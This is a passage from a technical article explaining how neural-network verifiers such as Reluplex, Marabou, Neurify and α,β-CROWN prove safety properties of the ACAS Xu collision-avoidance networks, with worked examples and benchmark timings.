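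The method found several completely safe regions, others that were safe only against particular labels, and some inputs with wrong labels when applied to one of the collision-avoidance networks and to MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Small regions make each proof easier, and the verifier can check them in parallel.

Unlike a fixed δ around an arbitrary point, the clusters adapt to the data, so they are small where labels mix and larger where they do not. This makes a counterexample more likely to be a real error but doesn't guarantee it. The correct advisory could change in a narrow strip that contains no data points, and a cluster could stretch across it. Points near the edge of a cluster are doubtful for the same reason, and Gopinath and colleagues expect consistent labels mainly deep inside. Someone who knows the system still has to judge the counterexamples.

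The method can also run without training data, on random inputs labelled by the network itself. The user then has to confirm that the labels are right, because otherwise the proofs would have the same weakness as local robustness.

### Properties that compare two runs

Some reasonable requirements can only be stated by comparing the scores for two inputs. For example, if an intruder moves farther away and nothing else changes, the score of COC should not get worse. Similarly, if an encounter is reflected left to right, the advisory should be reflected too. Neither example comes from the literature described above.

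A box cannot express this, because it limits each input separately. For the first example, the solver needs two copies of the network, one receiving x and the other x′, with ρ′ constrained to be at least ρ and the other four inputs constrained to be equal. A counterexample is a pair of inputs for which the COC score is higher at x′ than at x. The second example needs two different networks. When τ is 0, the system runs network 2-1 after a weak left advisory, but the mirror image of that situation follows a weak right advisory, for which the system runs network 3-1.

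Katz and colleagues had already stated one such property, global robustness, in 2017. It requires that whenever two inputs differ by at most δ in each coordinate, their scores for every advisory differ by at most ε. Because the property compares scores instead of advisories, it can hold across a border, where the advisory changes but the scores shift only slightly. Gopinath and colleagues note that the simpler version, which requires any two nearby inputs to get the same advisory, fails at every legitimate border.

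Checking global robustness requires two copies of the collision-avoidance network, with 600 ReLUs in total, and covers the whole input space instead of a small box. In 2017 the solver could do this only for small networks.

For years, the format VNN-COMP uses to state properties was a further obstacle. VNN-LIB 1.0 was a cut-down version of the language that general-purpose solvers read. It had no precise grammar and no shared parser, so tools differed slightly in what they accepted. It also could not refer to two networks, or to one network applied twice. People who wanted a richer property had to build it into the network. The LinearizeNN benchmark, for example, had to compare a network's output with a formula that depended on its input, so its designers added connections that carried the input values to the output layer, where the format could refer to them.

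VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, removes these limits. It has a formal grammar and typed variables, allows nonlinear arithmetic, and lets a property declare several networks. According to Ladner and colleagues, every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition had a version in the new format, and the organisers want to drop the old format next year.

Two new benchmarks, each with 50 instances, concern the collision-avoidance networks and exist only in the new format. Ladner and colleagues give the results but no definitions, because they had not received the descriptions, so the properties can be inferred only from the benchmarks' names.

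| Benchmark | Hold | Fail | Tools that settled all 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| monotonic_acasxu | 0 | 50 | α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV |
| isomorphic_acasxu | 46 | 4 | α,β-CROWN |

"Monotonic" suggests a requirement like the first example above, that a score moves in only one direction as some input grows. If so, 50 failures out of 50 are not surprising, because the networks only approximate a table and nothing in their training prevents small reversals. A strict requirement fails at the slightest reversal, even if no advisory changes. A version that tolerated reversals below some size would be more useful to the designers. The table itself may also not be monotonic in the chosen input, in which case a network that accurately reproduced it should fail.

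"Isomorphic" means having the same structure, so the second benchmark probably compares two networks with the same layout but possibly different weights. A developer could use such a comparison to prove that a network stays close to the original throughout a region after it is retrained or its weights are rounded to save memory. Only α,β-CROWN settled every instance, whereas three tools did so on the ordinary ACAS Xu benchmark. PyRAT proved 40 instances but found none of the four counterexamples, while Vibecheck proved 34 and found all four. Properties of pairs therefore seem harder for most tools, but without the properties' definitions nobody can tell how much the 46 proofs establish.

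### How much of the input space the properties cover

Each proof covers only the input region its property specifies, and the regions in the table are small. Property 1 applies to 7.9% of the range of distances, 5% of the ownship's speeds and 5% of the intruder's speeds, or about 0.02% of a network's input space. All the proved properties combined cover roughly the same share of the input space for 44 of the 45 networks, and about 0.07% for network 1-1, where property 6 adds to the total.

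Even this overstates what is known about the advisories, because property 1 limits only a score. On most of the networks, properties 3 and 4 are the only proved properties that restrict the advisory itself. Property 3 covers about one part in 40 million of the input space. Property 4 applies only where ψ is exactly zero, so its region has no volume.

Volume is a crude measure, since a close head-on encounter matters more than most of the space. But the proved properties that restrict the advisory also leave out intruders crossing from the side. In all of them, the intruder flies within about two and a half degrees of the ownship's direction or of the opposite direction. Regions derived from data, as in DeepSafe, need not have this gap, because the training data include all headings.

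A property's description in words can make its region sound wider than it is, so anyone relying on a proof has to check the numerical bounds. Katz and colleagues summarise property 6 as saying that the network advises COC if the intruder is sufficiently far away. The region in their appendix allows the intruder's relative heading, ψ, to vary by only 0.005 radians (0.3 degrees), about 1/1,250 of the full circle. It also excludes intruders within 40 degrees of straight ahead.

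Finally, a proved property may offer little protection. Under property 3, the network never gives the ownship COC when an intruder is approaching head-on from at most 1,800 feet away. At the speeds the property covers, the aircraft meet within 0.93 seconds. A strong turn of 3 degrees per second, begun at once, would move the ownship about 22 feet sideways in that time. To prevent a collision, the system would have to recommend the turn much earlier, at a distance property 3 does not cover.

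## How does a solver prove a statement about infinitely many inputs?

Property 3 may do little to protect an aircraft, but its proof rules out COC at all of the infinitely many inputs in the property's box. A solver can prove this in a finite number of steps because a ReLU network consists of linear pieces.

### Infinitely many inputs, finitely many cases

A ReLU is active when its weighted sum is zero or more, and inactive when the sum is zero or less. In either state, its output is a linear function of the sum. So if we know the states of all 300 ReLUs in a network, we can write each of the five scores as a weighted sum of the five inputs plus a constant.

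That formula applies only to the inputs that put the ReLUs in those states. These inputs satisfy 300 linear inequalities, one for each ReLU, so they form a polyhedron, a region with flat faces. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), Bunel, Lu and colleagues call a network piecewise linear if its input region can be divided into such polyhedra, with the network linear on each. Their definition also covers the convolutional and max-pooling layers of many image classifiers, but not smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid.

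Within one polyhedron, the search for a counterexample involves only linear constraints: the limits on the inputs, the 300 inequalities and the comparisons between scores. The simplex method, a standard procedure for such problems, either finds a counterexample or shows that none exists. If none exists, the statement holds for every input in the polyhedron.

There are too many cases to check one by one. Each of the 300 ReLUs has two possible states, so there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need more than 10⁷³ years.

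Most combinations of ReLU states never occur. The three ReLUs in the bump function described earlier switch on one after another as x grows, so only four of their eight combinations are possible. In a collision-avoidance network, each of the 50 ReLUs in the first layer changes state across a flat boundary in the five-dimensional input space, and 50 such boundaries can divide the space into at most 2,369,936 pieces. Each later layer can divide every piece into up to that many again, so six layers can produce at most about 10³⁸ pieces. That is still far too many to check one at a time, so a practical solver has to rule out huge numbers of cases at once.

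General-purpose solvers were poor at this. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver combines a search over either-or choices with a specialised procedure for one kind of constraint, such as linear arithmetic. The obvious way to encode a ReLU is as an either-or choice, but in the worst case the solver then has to try every combination. Katz and colleagues report that this also happens in practice, and that earlier dedicated tools had managed only very small networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Their solver, Reluplex (from "ReLU" and "simplex"), postpones the either-or choices as long as it can. Gopinath and colleagues describe it as handling the linear constraints eagerly and the ReLUs lazily.

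### Two variables for every ReLU

Reluplex represents each ReLU with two variables, its input s (a weighted sum) and its output r. Linear equations relate each s to the previous layer's outputs. The solver stores the rule r = max(0, s) separately and allows the pair to violate it temporarily. A pair that violates the rule is called a broken pair.

Each equation also has an error variable e, the difference between its two sides, which must end up at zero. Each of the 45 networks therefore needs 915 variables: 5 for the inputs, 600 for the ReLUs, 5 for the scores and 305 for the errors.

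The simplex method keeps a current value for every variable, starting at zero, and a lower and an upper limit for each. It also keeps a set of equations called the tableau. Each equation in the tableau expresses one variable, called basic, in terms of others, called non-basic. The method changes the values with two operations:

- An update changes the value of a non-basic variable and recalculates every basic variable that depends on it, so the equations stay true throughout.
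- A pivot makes a basic variable non-basic. It takes the variable's equation and solves it for one of the non-basic variables instead, so the two swap roles. This rewrites the equations without changing their solutions.

If a basic variable lies outside its limits, the solver pivots it with a non-basic variable in the same equation that can still move in the direction needed to correct it, then updates the out-of-limits variable to a value within its limits. If the equation has no such non-basic variable, the constraints contradict each other and the solver returns UNSAT.

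Reluplex adds a step that repairs a broken pair, either by setting r to max(0, s) or, if r is not negative, by setting s to r. The solver can change only non-basic variables directly, so it may have to pivot first. It always brings variables back within their limits before it repairs any pair.

### A small network, worked to its answer

Katz and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a network that has one input x, two ReLUs and one output y:

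s₁ = x, s₂ = −x, y = r₁ + r₂

The network computes the absolute value of x. The paper describes the output as always identical to the input, which is true for the range it uses, 0 to 1, but for a negative x the output is −x.

The query is whether some input between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. The error variables are e₁ = s₁ − x, e₂ = s₂ + x and e₃ = y − r₁ − r₂.

| Step | x | s₁ | r₁ | s₂ | r₂ | y | Remaining problem |
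|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| 1. Raise y to 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | e₃ is 0.5 |
| 2. Pivot e₃ with r₁, set e₃ to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | r₁ is 0.5 but s₁ is 0 |
| 3. Repair the pair by raising s₁ to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | e₁ is 0.5 |
| 4. Pivot e₁ with x, set e₁ to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | e₂ is 0.5 |
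| 5. Pivot e₂ with s₂, set e₂ to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | none |

In step 2, for example, the pivot turns e₃ = y − r₁ − r₂ into r₁ = y − r₂ − e₃. Setting e₃ to zero then makes r₁ equal to 0.5.

After step 5, every variable is within its limits and both pairs obey the ReLU rule, so the solver returns SAT with x = 0.5. If the property had been that the output stays below 0.5, this input would be a counterexample. The two ReLUs have four combinations of states, but the solver never had to choose a state for either of them.

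### How every branch closes

A proof needs the answer UNSAT, and repairs alone often cannot reach it. Bunel and colleagues use a network much like the last one, with two inputs that each run from −2 to 2:

s₁ = x₁ + x₂, s₂ = −x₁ − x₂, y = −r₁ − r₂

The property is that y is always greater than −5, so a counterexample is an input for which y is −5 or less. Both sums lie between −4 and 4, so r₁ and r₂ are each at most 4. These limits show only that y is at least −8, which neither proves nor disproves the property.

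Bunel and colleagues trace the first steps of a Reluplex run. The solver satisfies the output constraint by setting r₁ to 1 and r₂ to 4, which makes y equal to −5. It repairs the second pair by setting s₂ to 4. The equations then force x₁ and x₂ to −2, and s₁ to −4. This leaves the first pair broken, because r₁ is 1 and should be 0.

The paper's trace stops there. If the solver next set r₁ to 0, y would rise to −4, and since r₂ is already at its limit, the solver could lower y again only by raising r₁ back to 1. If it set s₁ to 1 instead, s₂ would become −1, which would break the second pair. No repair can succeed, because no counterexample exists.

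To avoid going round for ever, Reluplex counts the repairs to each pair and splits the pair when the count reaches five. It then solves two separate problems, one for each state of the ReLU:

- If the first ReLU is inactive, r₁ is 0 and y equals −r₂, which is at least −4. That contradicts the requirement that y be −5 or less, so this branch is UNSAT.
- If the first ReLU is active, s₁ is at least 0. Since s₂ = −s₁, the second sum is at most 0, so r₂ is 0 and y equals −r₁. That is also at least −4, so this branch is UNSAT too.

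Both branches have closed, so the property holds at every point of the square. A proof about a collision-avoidance network has the same form but can have hundreds of thousands of branches.

A tree of closed branches amounts to a proof because, as Katz and colleagues show, no step can rule out a real counterexample. Pivots leave the solutions of the equations unchanged, and a split loses no solutions because every s is either at least zero or at most zero. A counterexample would therefore still satisfy all the constraints of some open branch, so none can exist once every branch has ended in UNSAT. For a SAT answer, one successful branch is enough.

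The threshold of five came from trial and error. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) leaves the threshold as a parameter in its version of Reluplex. Any fixed threshold guarantees that the search ends, provided that the simplex steps follow a strategy known to terminate. At worst, the solver splits every ReLU, which leaves an ordinary linear problem in each branch.

### Why a few splits can settle the other ReLUs

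In the active branch above, splitting one ReLU also determined the state of the other. Reluplex looks for such consequences by tightening limits. If a variable is a weighted sum of others, its lower limit must be at least

Σ (positive weight × lower limit) + Σ (negative weight × upper limit)

and the upper limit follows in the same way, with the two kinds of limit exchanged. Suppose s = 2p − 3q, where p lies between 1 and 2 and q between 0 and 0.5. The smallest possible s is 2 × 1 − 3 × 0.5 = 0.5. The sum is always positive, so this ReLU is active in the whole branch and the solver never needs to split it. If q could be as large as 1, s could be anywhere from −1 to 4. The ReLU would then be unstable, meaning that both of its states are still possible.

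Tightening only discards values that no solution can have, so it is safe in a proof. It also lets one split settle other ReLUs. If an unstable ReLU's sum lies between −3 and 5, its result lies between 0 and 5 before the split. After the split, the result is exactly 0 in the inactive branch and equals the sum in the active branch. Each of the 50 neurons in the next layer includes this result in its own weighted sum, so their limits tighten too. Some of those sums are then entirely positive or entirely negative, which settles their ReLUs and tightens the limits in the layer after that. The split's constraint on the sum also restricts the inputs, and through them other neurons in the same layer.

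Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting about 10% of the ReLUs, or 30 out of 300, tightening the bounds settled the rest. A tree 30 splits deep has at most about a billion branches, compared with 10⁹⁰ combinations for all 300 ReLUs, and most real trees are much smaller because the solver rules out many branches early.

Tightening variables' limits takes time, and ordinary simplex programs do it sparingly. Reluplex tightens the limits of one variable after every pivot and goes through the whole tableau once every few thousand pivots. The extra time is worthwhile because each settled ReLU can halve the remaining search.

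Tightening can also expose a contradiction, when a variable's lower limit rises above its upper limit. The solver then abandons the branch and can often undo more than one split. Suppose it has made eight nested splits and finds a contradiction that follows from the fifth. Trying the other states of the sixth, seventh and eighth ReLUs would lead to the same contradiction, so the solver undoes those three splits at once. SAT and SMT solvers have long used this technique, called conflict analysis.

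Another shortcut helps only in finding counterexamples. If the lower limit of a sum is slightly below zero, the solver can treat the limit as zero and the ReLU as active. Any solution it then finds also solves the original problem. But if it finds none, the original problem may still have a solution among the values it left out, so an UNSAT answer reached this way doesn't prove the statement.

### Reluplex against general-purpose solvers

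Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with four SMT solvers (CVC4, Z3, Yices and MathSat) and with Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear problems that can also handle either-or choices. They picked two of the 45 networks arbitrarily and ran eight simple queries about whether a certain score could reach a certain value. They gave each solver four hours per query.

| Solver | Queries solved | Time per solved query |
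|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | 0 | none solved |
| Z3 | 0 | none solved |
| Yices | 2 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSat | 2 | 2,040 and 9,780 seconds |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1 second each |
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |

Reluplex needed 137 seconds for all eight. Gurobi was faster on the easiest ones, taking one second where Reluplex took up to eight seconds. Judging by its logs, Gurobi was quick whenever it could avoid splitting into cases and timed out whenever it could not.

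Apart from the ReLUs, the SMT solvers were also at a disadvantage because they calculate with exact fractions. Reluplex uses floating-point numbers, which are usually at least ten times faster but can introduce rounding errors. All eight queries were satisfiable, so the comparison measures how fast the solvers find an input that satisfies a query, and none of the eight answers proves a statement about all inputs.

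The way the problem was described to Gurobi may explain part of Reluplex's advantage, but not all of it. Katz and colleagues gave Gurobi a yes-or-no variable δ for each ReLU, equal to 1 if the ReLU is active and 0 if not, and constraints such as r ≤ M·δ, where M is a very large constant. Solvers of this type first let δ be any fraction between 0 and 1. If M is a million, a δ of 0.00001 already allows r to be 10, so the constraint barely restricts r until the solver splits. If the ReLU's input can never exceed 4, using 4 instead of M makes the constraint much stronger. Bunel and colleagues tried Gurobi with calculated limits of this kind, and within two hours per query it still solved fewer ACAS Xu queries than Reluplex.

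### What the real properties cost

The ten properties took far longer to check than the simple queries. For property 1, Reluplex needed 394,517 seconds and 1,522,384 splits to finish 41 networks. The table gives averages per network. "Deepest nesting" is the largest number of splits active at the same time.

| Property | Answer | Networks | Time per network | Splits per network | Deepest nesting |
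|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | holds | 41 | 2.7 hours | 37,131 | 47 |
| 2 | holds | 1 | 8 minutes | 88,388 | 55 |
| 2 | fails | 35 | 39 minutes | 8,129 | 44 |
| 3 | holds | 42 | 11 minutes | 1,240 | 22 |
| 4 | holds | 42 | 5 minutes | 570 | 21 |
| 5 | holds | 1 | 5.4 hours | 58,914 | 46 |
| 6 | holds | 1 | 50 hours | 548,496 | 50 |
| 8 | fails | 1 | 11 hours | 116,697 | 69 |
| 9 | holds | 1 | 28 hours | 227,002 | 48 |
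| 10 | holds | 1 | 5.5 hours | 88,520 | 49 |

Together these runs took just over ten days, not counting property 7 and the four networks for which the solver timed out on property 1. The single proof of property 2 averages about 190 splits per second, while every other row averages between two and five, so the time or the number of splits listed for property 2 may be a misprint.

The nesting figures help interpret the 10% remark. The deepest branches split about 7% of the 300 ReLUs for properties 3 and 4, and 15% to 23% for the others, though most branches in those other trees may have closed much sooner. The trees were also sparse. The average proof of property 4 needed fewer than 600 branches, whereas a full tree 21 levels deep would have about two million.

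Much of the difference in solving time comes from the size of the input region. Property 1 allows the intruder to be in any direction and on any heading, while property 4 fixes its heading and confines it to a narrow angle ahead. In a small region, most weighted sums vary little, so the solver can settle more of the ReLUs before the first split.

The local robustness tests by Katz and colleagues isolate this effect because only the size of the box changes. Around one of the five points, Reluplex took 14,560 seconds, or about four hours, to prove that the advisory was constant for δ = 0.1. It took 1,331 seconds for δ = 0.05 and only 6 for δ = 0.01. Another point shows how much easier it is to find a counterexample than to prove that there is none. Reluplex found one in 24 seconds for δ = 0.05, but took 609 seconds to prove that none existed for δ = 0.025, although the box was 32 times smaller.

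Proof time depends on more than the size of the input box. The box for property 5 is smaller than the one for property 3, yet the proof took almost 30 times as long, partly because property 5 takes four queries, one for each of the other advisories, and property 3 takes only one. Small gaps between scores probably add to the time too. To prove property 5, the solver must show that strong right always beats weak right, and the scores of two such similar turns may be close. If they are, the solver needs tight limits on both scores before it can close a branch. Property 6 also takes one query for each of the other advisories, in each of the two boxes that make up its region, for a total of eight queries that would average about six hours each.

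Bunel and colleagues later ran Reluplex on 188 ACAS Xu queries, using a single processor core and a two-hour limit per query. It solved 79% of them without errors. This fits the original timings, in which proofs of property 1 took more than two hours on average.

### Marabou, the successor

Reluplex was a proof of concept built on an existing open-source program for linear problems. Its successor, Marabou, began as a reimplementation of the same procedure with its own simplex engine. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes its main addition, a mode that divides the input region into smaller boxes and works on several at once. Smaller boxes put tighter limits on the neurons' values, so more ReLUs are known to be active or inactive from the start. Marabou verified each of the ACAS Xu benchmarks within an hour on four processor cores.

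*Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) reports that the tool no longer uses the Reluplex repairs by default. Reluplex repairs one pair at a time, and repairing one can break another. The replacement, DeepSoI, adds up how badly all the pairs violate the ReLU rule and tries to reduce that total to zero. If it succeeds, it has found a counterexample. Otherwise, the solver splits the ReLU that it estimates has the largest effect on the total. Marabou still closes branches one by one, and it is still used on the collision-avoidance networks. Its developers entered it for the ACAS Xu benchmark in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024).

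Marabou can also output its proofs, which Reluplex could not. For every closed branch, it records one multiplier for each equation. Multiplying the equations by these numbers and adding the results gives a single equation that the variables cannot satisfy within their limits. In the example above, the equation for the inactive branch is y = −r₂, which cannot hold if y is at most −5 and r₂ is at most 4. A separate checker can go through the tree and confirm each contradiction without repeating the search.

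Wu and colleagues report such certificates for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu benchmarks. Together, the certificates contain more than 1.46 million closed branches, an average of about 13,000 per proof. If the 180 benchmarks are properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, then 45 of them have counterexamples and cannot be proved. That would leave 22 benchmarks where the property holds but there is no certificate.

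## How did proofs that took hours come to take under two minutes?

Reluplex needed 50 hours and more than half a million splits to prove property 6. At VNN-COMP 2026, three verifiers settled that property and the other 185 ACAS Xu instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. They still divide a problem into cases, as Reluplex does, but they close each case with less computation. Reluplex runs the simplex method on 915 variables. The newer tools mostly multiply matrices to calculate bounds on the network's outputs, and they close a case once these bounds rule out a counterexample.

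### Limits for a whole region at once

Bound propagation computes, layer by layer, limits that a network's values cannot exceed on an input region. Suppose a network has one input x, which runs from −1 to 1, and the margin of COC (its score minus the lowest of the other scores) is

d = 1.2 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

If d is always positive, the network never advises COC. The two ReLUs add up to the absolute value of x, which is at most 1, so the true minimum of d is 0.2 and the property holds.

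The simplest bound propagation tracks an interval for each value. Each ReLU here lies between 0 and 1, so intervals give d ≥ 1.2 − 1 − 1 = −0.8, which proves nothing. The calculation allows both ReLUs to equal 1 at once, although the first equals 1 only at x = 1 and the second only at x = −1.

A better method writes each limit as a formula in x. If a ReLU's input s lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then its output never rises above the straight line that joins the two ends of its graph:

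ReLU(s) ≤ u·(s − l)/(u − l)

Replacing a ReLU with such lines is a relaxation, because the lines allow values that the ReLU never takes. For both ReLUs in the example, l is −1 and u is 1, so the upper limits are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. These add up to 1 for every x, which proves d ≥ 0.2, the true minimum, without splitting anything.

The line is farthest from the ReLU at s = 0, where the gap is −l·u/(u − l). In *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) compare this with the gap of u from using the constant u as the upper limit. In the example the two gaps are 0.5 and 1. For a neuron that is only just unstable, such as one with l = −0.01 and u = 1, the line is off by less than 0.01, while the constant is still off by up to 1.

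In a full network, a tool such as CROWN starts from the margin, written as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, and works backwards. To get a lower limit on the margin, it replaces each unstable ReLU with its upper line if the weight is negative and with a lower line if the weight is positive. It then substitutes the previous layer's weighted sums and repeats the process until only the five inputs remain. It sets each input to whichever end of its range makes the formula smallest. Each neuron's lines depend on its l and u, so CROWN must first do the same calculation for each earlier layer.

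### Why the slopes need tuning

There is only one best upper line, but many lower lines are possible. For any slope α from 0 to 1, ReLU(s) is at least α·s. The best choice depends on the rest of the formula. Take

d = 0.1 + ReLU(x) − 0.5x

with x again between −1 and 1. The lower line gives d ≥ 0.1 + (α − 0.5)x, and the smallest value of the right-hand side over the interval is 0.1 − |α − 0.5|.

| Slope α | Proved lower limit on d |
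|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1 | −0.4 |

Only slopes between 0.4 and 0.6 prove that d is positive, so the two simplest choices, 0 and 1, both fail. A slope of 0.5 gives the true minimum.

A network can have hundreds of unstable neurons, each with its own slope. α-CROWN finds good slopes by gradient ascent. It calculates how the final limit would change with each slope, adjusts all the slopes slightly to raise the limit, and repeats. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid limit, so a poor search can weaken the result but cannot make it false. The search can stop as soon as the limit is above zero. According to the developers' description, which Ladner and colleagues reprint, the search improves the limits on the hidden layers and the output together.

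A fixed rule sometimes works as well. Wang and colleagues' tool, Neurify, gives the lower line the same slope as the upper line, u/(u − l), which happens to be 0.5 in this example. But if x runs from −1 to 3, the rule gives 0.75, and the limit 0.1 + 0.25x falls to −0.15 at x = −1. A slope of 0.5 would still prove d ≥ 0.1.

### Splitting inputs

When the limits are too loose, a verifier can split the region and bound each part separately, a method called branch and bound. The search ends when the verifier has proved every part or found a counterexample.

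In the first example, even the interval method works after a single split. If x runs from 0 to 1, ReLU(−x) is zero and ReLU(x) is at most 1, so d is at least 0.2. The same bound holds for x from −1 to 0, with the two ReLUs exchanged.

Splitting inputs works well for the collision-avoidance networks because they have only five inputs. Halving the range of every input once produces 2⁵ = 32 boxes, and halving four times produces about a million, each a sixteenth as wide as the original in every direction. In practice a verifier needs far fewer, because it splits only the boxes it hasn't yet proved. It can also split the input that most affects the margin.

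Cutting the input box narrows the range of many neurons at once, since every neuron depends on the inputs. Wang and colleagues note that the error of interval bounds shrinks as the box narrows, because a network's slope is limited. With the straight-line relaxation, the gap at a neuron is at most a quarter of its input range, u − l, and it disappears once that input can no longer change sign.

This advantage disappears when a network has many inputs. A small greyscale picture of a digit has 784 pixels, and halving the range of each pixel once would produce about 10²³⁶ boxes.

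### Splitting neurons, and the β in α,β-CROWN

A verifier can also split on a neuron, as Reluplex does, with one branch for s ≥ 0 and one for s ≤ 0. The number of inputs then matters less, but the remaining region is usually no longer a box, because a condition such as 2x₁ − 3x₂ ≥ 0 cuts across the box at an angle. Bound propagation takes the worst value of each input separately, so it cannot use such a condition directly.

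In the second example, x is at least 0 and d equals 0.1 + 0.5x in the branch where the ReLU is active. If the tool still minimises d over the whole interval from −1 to 1, it gets −0.4 at x = −1, which is outside this branch. With one input the tool could shrink the interval, but with several inputs a condition on a neuron rarely corresponds to a smaller box.

β-CROWN instead adds the condition to the formula. It picks a number β ≥ 0 and subtracts β·x. Since x is not negative in this branch, the subtraction can only lower the result, so

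d ≥ 0.1 + (0.5 − β)x

is a valid limit everywhere in the branch. With β = 0.5, the x disappears and d is at least 0.1. In the inactive branch, d equals 0.1 − 0.5x and x is at most 0, so the tool adds β·x instead, and β = 0.5 proves the same limit. Any β ≥ 0 is safe, so the gradient search that tunes the slopes can tune these multipliers too, with no need for a separate linear solver.

α,β-CROWN combines these methods with several others. It can add cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that exclude some of the impossible values a relaxation allows. For smaller networks it can also pass the problem to a solver that handles either-or choices, together with the tight limits it has already found.

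A further addition, Clip-and-Verify, removes parts of a region that need no more work, according to the developers' account reprinted in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). For example, in the case where x ran from −1 to 3, the limit 0.1 + 0.25x failed at x = −1, but it is positive wherever x is above −0.4. Only the stretch from −1 to −0.4 still needs checking, and there the ReLU is always inactive, so d is at least 0.3. The developers say this addition more than halved the problem size and running time on one set of hard problems about the stability of controllers.

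### What a graphics processor adds

The limits for one box do not depend on those for another, so a graphics processor (GPU) can calculate the limits for thousands of boxes at the same time. The simplex method is harder to run in parallel because each pivot depends on the one before.

CROWN needs just under three million multiplications to bound all the neurons and the five scores of one of the 45 networks over one box. A GPU that performs ten trillion operations a second could in theory bound more than a million boxes a second, though real programs reach only a fraction of that. Reluplex managed between two and five splits a second on most of the ten properties. The two rates are not quite comparable, since one Reluplex split can settle more than one box does, but a verifier can check many more cases when each takes so little computation.

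### Zonotopes and star sets

Some verifiers propagate a geometric set of possible values instead of a formula for each limit. A zonotope is the set of all points formed by adding fixed vectors to a centre point, with each vector multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. A star set has the same form, but its multipliers can be restricted by any list of linear constraints. Both are easy to propagate through a layer's weighted sums, because the verifier only has to multiply the centre and the vectors by the weights and add the constants to the centre.

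Zonotopes and stars differ in how they enclose an unstable ReLU. A zonotope encloses the ReLU's graph in a parallelogram, bounded by the same pair of parallel lines that Neurify uses. A star can enclose it in a triangle, because it can keep both lower limits, r ≥ 0 and r ≥ s, along with the upper line. In the second example above, the triangle is enough to prove d ≥ 0.1 without searching for a slope. But finding each neuron's range with a star requires solving linear optimisation problems, while a zonotope only requires adding up absolute values.

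Star sets can also be exact. The tool cuts a star in two at each unstable ReLU and sets the neuron's value to zero in the inactive half. This can produce up to 2³⁰⁰ stars for any one of the 45 networks. In *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues found that network 2-8 needed only 421 stars over the input box of property 3.

The comparison covers eleven networks for which property 3 holds, and each method's time is the total for all eleven. The "one lower line" method keeps the triangle's upper line but uses only r ≥ 0 as the lower bound.

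| Method | Cores | Proved | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 1 | 11 | 4,188 s |
| Exact stars | 90 | 11 | 270 s |
| One approximate star | 1 | 11 | 65 s |
| One lower line | 1 | 5 | 64 s |
| Zonotope | 1 | 4 | 0.8 s |

The extra constraint in the triangle raised the number of proofs from five to eleven and added almost no time. But Tran and colleagues wrote their own versions of the last two methods, and the original programs may run at different speeds. The zonotope was about 80 times faster than the single star, so it is useful as a first attempt even though it usually failed.

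The exact method can also find every counterexample, not just the one that a SAT answer provides. Tran and colleagues made up a property that network 2-8 violates within the input box of property 3. Of the 421 stars, 60 reached forbidden outputs, and tracing them back to the inputs took less than a second. This gave the complete set of inputs that violate the property, so a designer could see how much of the box they fill.

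nnenum, a verifier from Stony Brook University, combines the two approaches. It uses cheap approximate sets where they are enough and splits stars where they are not, so it remains complete.

### From ReluVal to Neurify

ReluVal, an earlier tool by Wang and colleagues, introduced much of this to the collision-avoidance networks in 2018. It wrote limits as formulas in the inputs while the ReLUs were stable. At an unstable ReLU it used the constants 0 and u instead, and it made up for the lost precision by repeatedly halving the input ranges.

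Neurify followed the same year and replaced the constants with straight lines. It also split neurons instead of inputs, starting with those that had the largest estimated effect on the output, and gave each branch to a linear solver. Any solution the solver found might be a false alarm caused by the relaxation, so Neurify ran it through the real network. If it was not a counterexample, Neurify split another neuron.

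Wang and colleagues list the times of all three tools. The table gives times for six of the ten original properties and the total for all ten. The time for each property covers all the networks tested on it.

| Property | Reluplex | ReluVal | Neurify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 123 hours | 4.1 hours | 7.6 minutes |
| 2 | 34 hours | 33 hours | 4.6 hours |
| 3 | 9.7 hours | 5.3 hours | 10 minutes |
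| 6 | 61 hours | 47 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| 7 | over 24 hours | 2.6 hours | 9.4 minutes |
| 9 | 32 hours | 4.3 hours | 15 minutes |
| All ten | over 313 hours | 49 hours | 5.3 hours |

In total, Neurify was about 9 times faster than ReluVal and at least 59 times faster than Reluplex. The paper's own headline figure is 5,000 times faster than Reluplex, which the introduction calls an average and the experiments section a maximum. Neither fits the paper's table, where the ratio for property 6 alone is almost 149,000. Ratios like that say little about the hard cases. Property 2 took up 86% of Neurify's total time, and there the gain over Reluplex was only about eightfold. (A rounding bug also made Reluplex stop early on two of the networks for property 2, so its time there is too low.)

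Neurify still needed more than two minutes for some single networks. It took 9 minutes on property 7 and 15 minutes on property 9, each of which concerns only one network. The slope search of α-CROWN and the split constraints of β-CROWN both appeared in 2021. GPU programs that combine limits like these with branch and bound now lead the yearly competition.

### The 2026 results, with and without branching

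The table shows how eight of the thirteen tools at VNN-COMP 2026 did on the 186 ACAS Xu instances.

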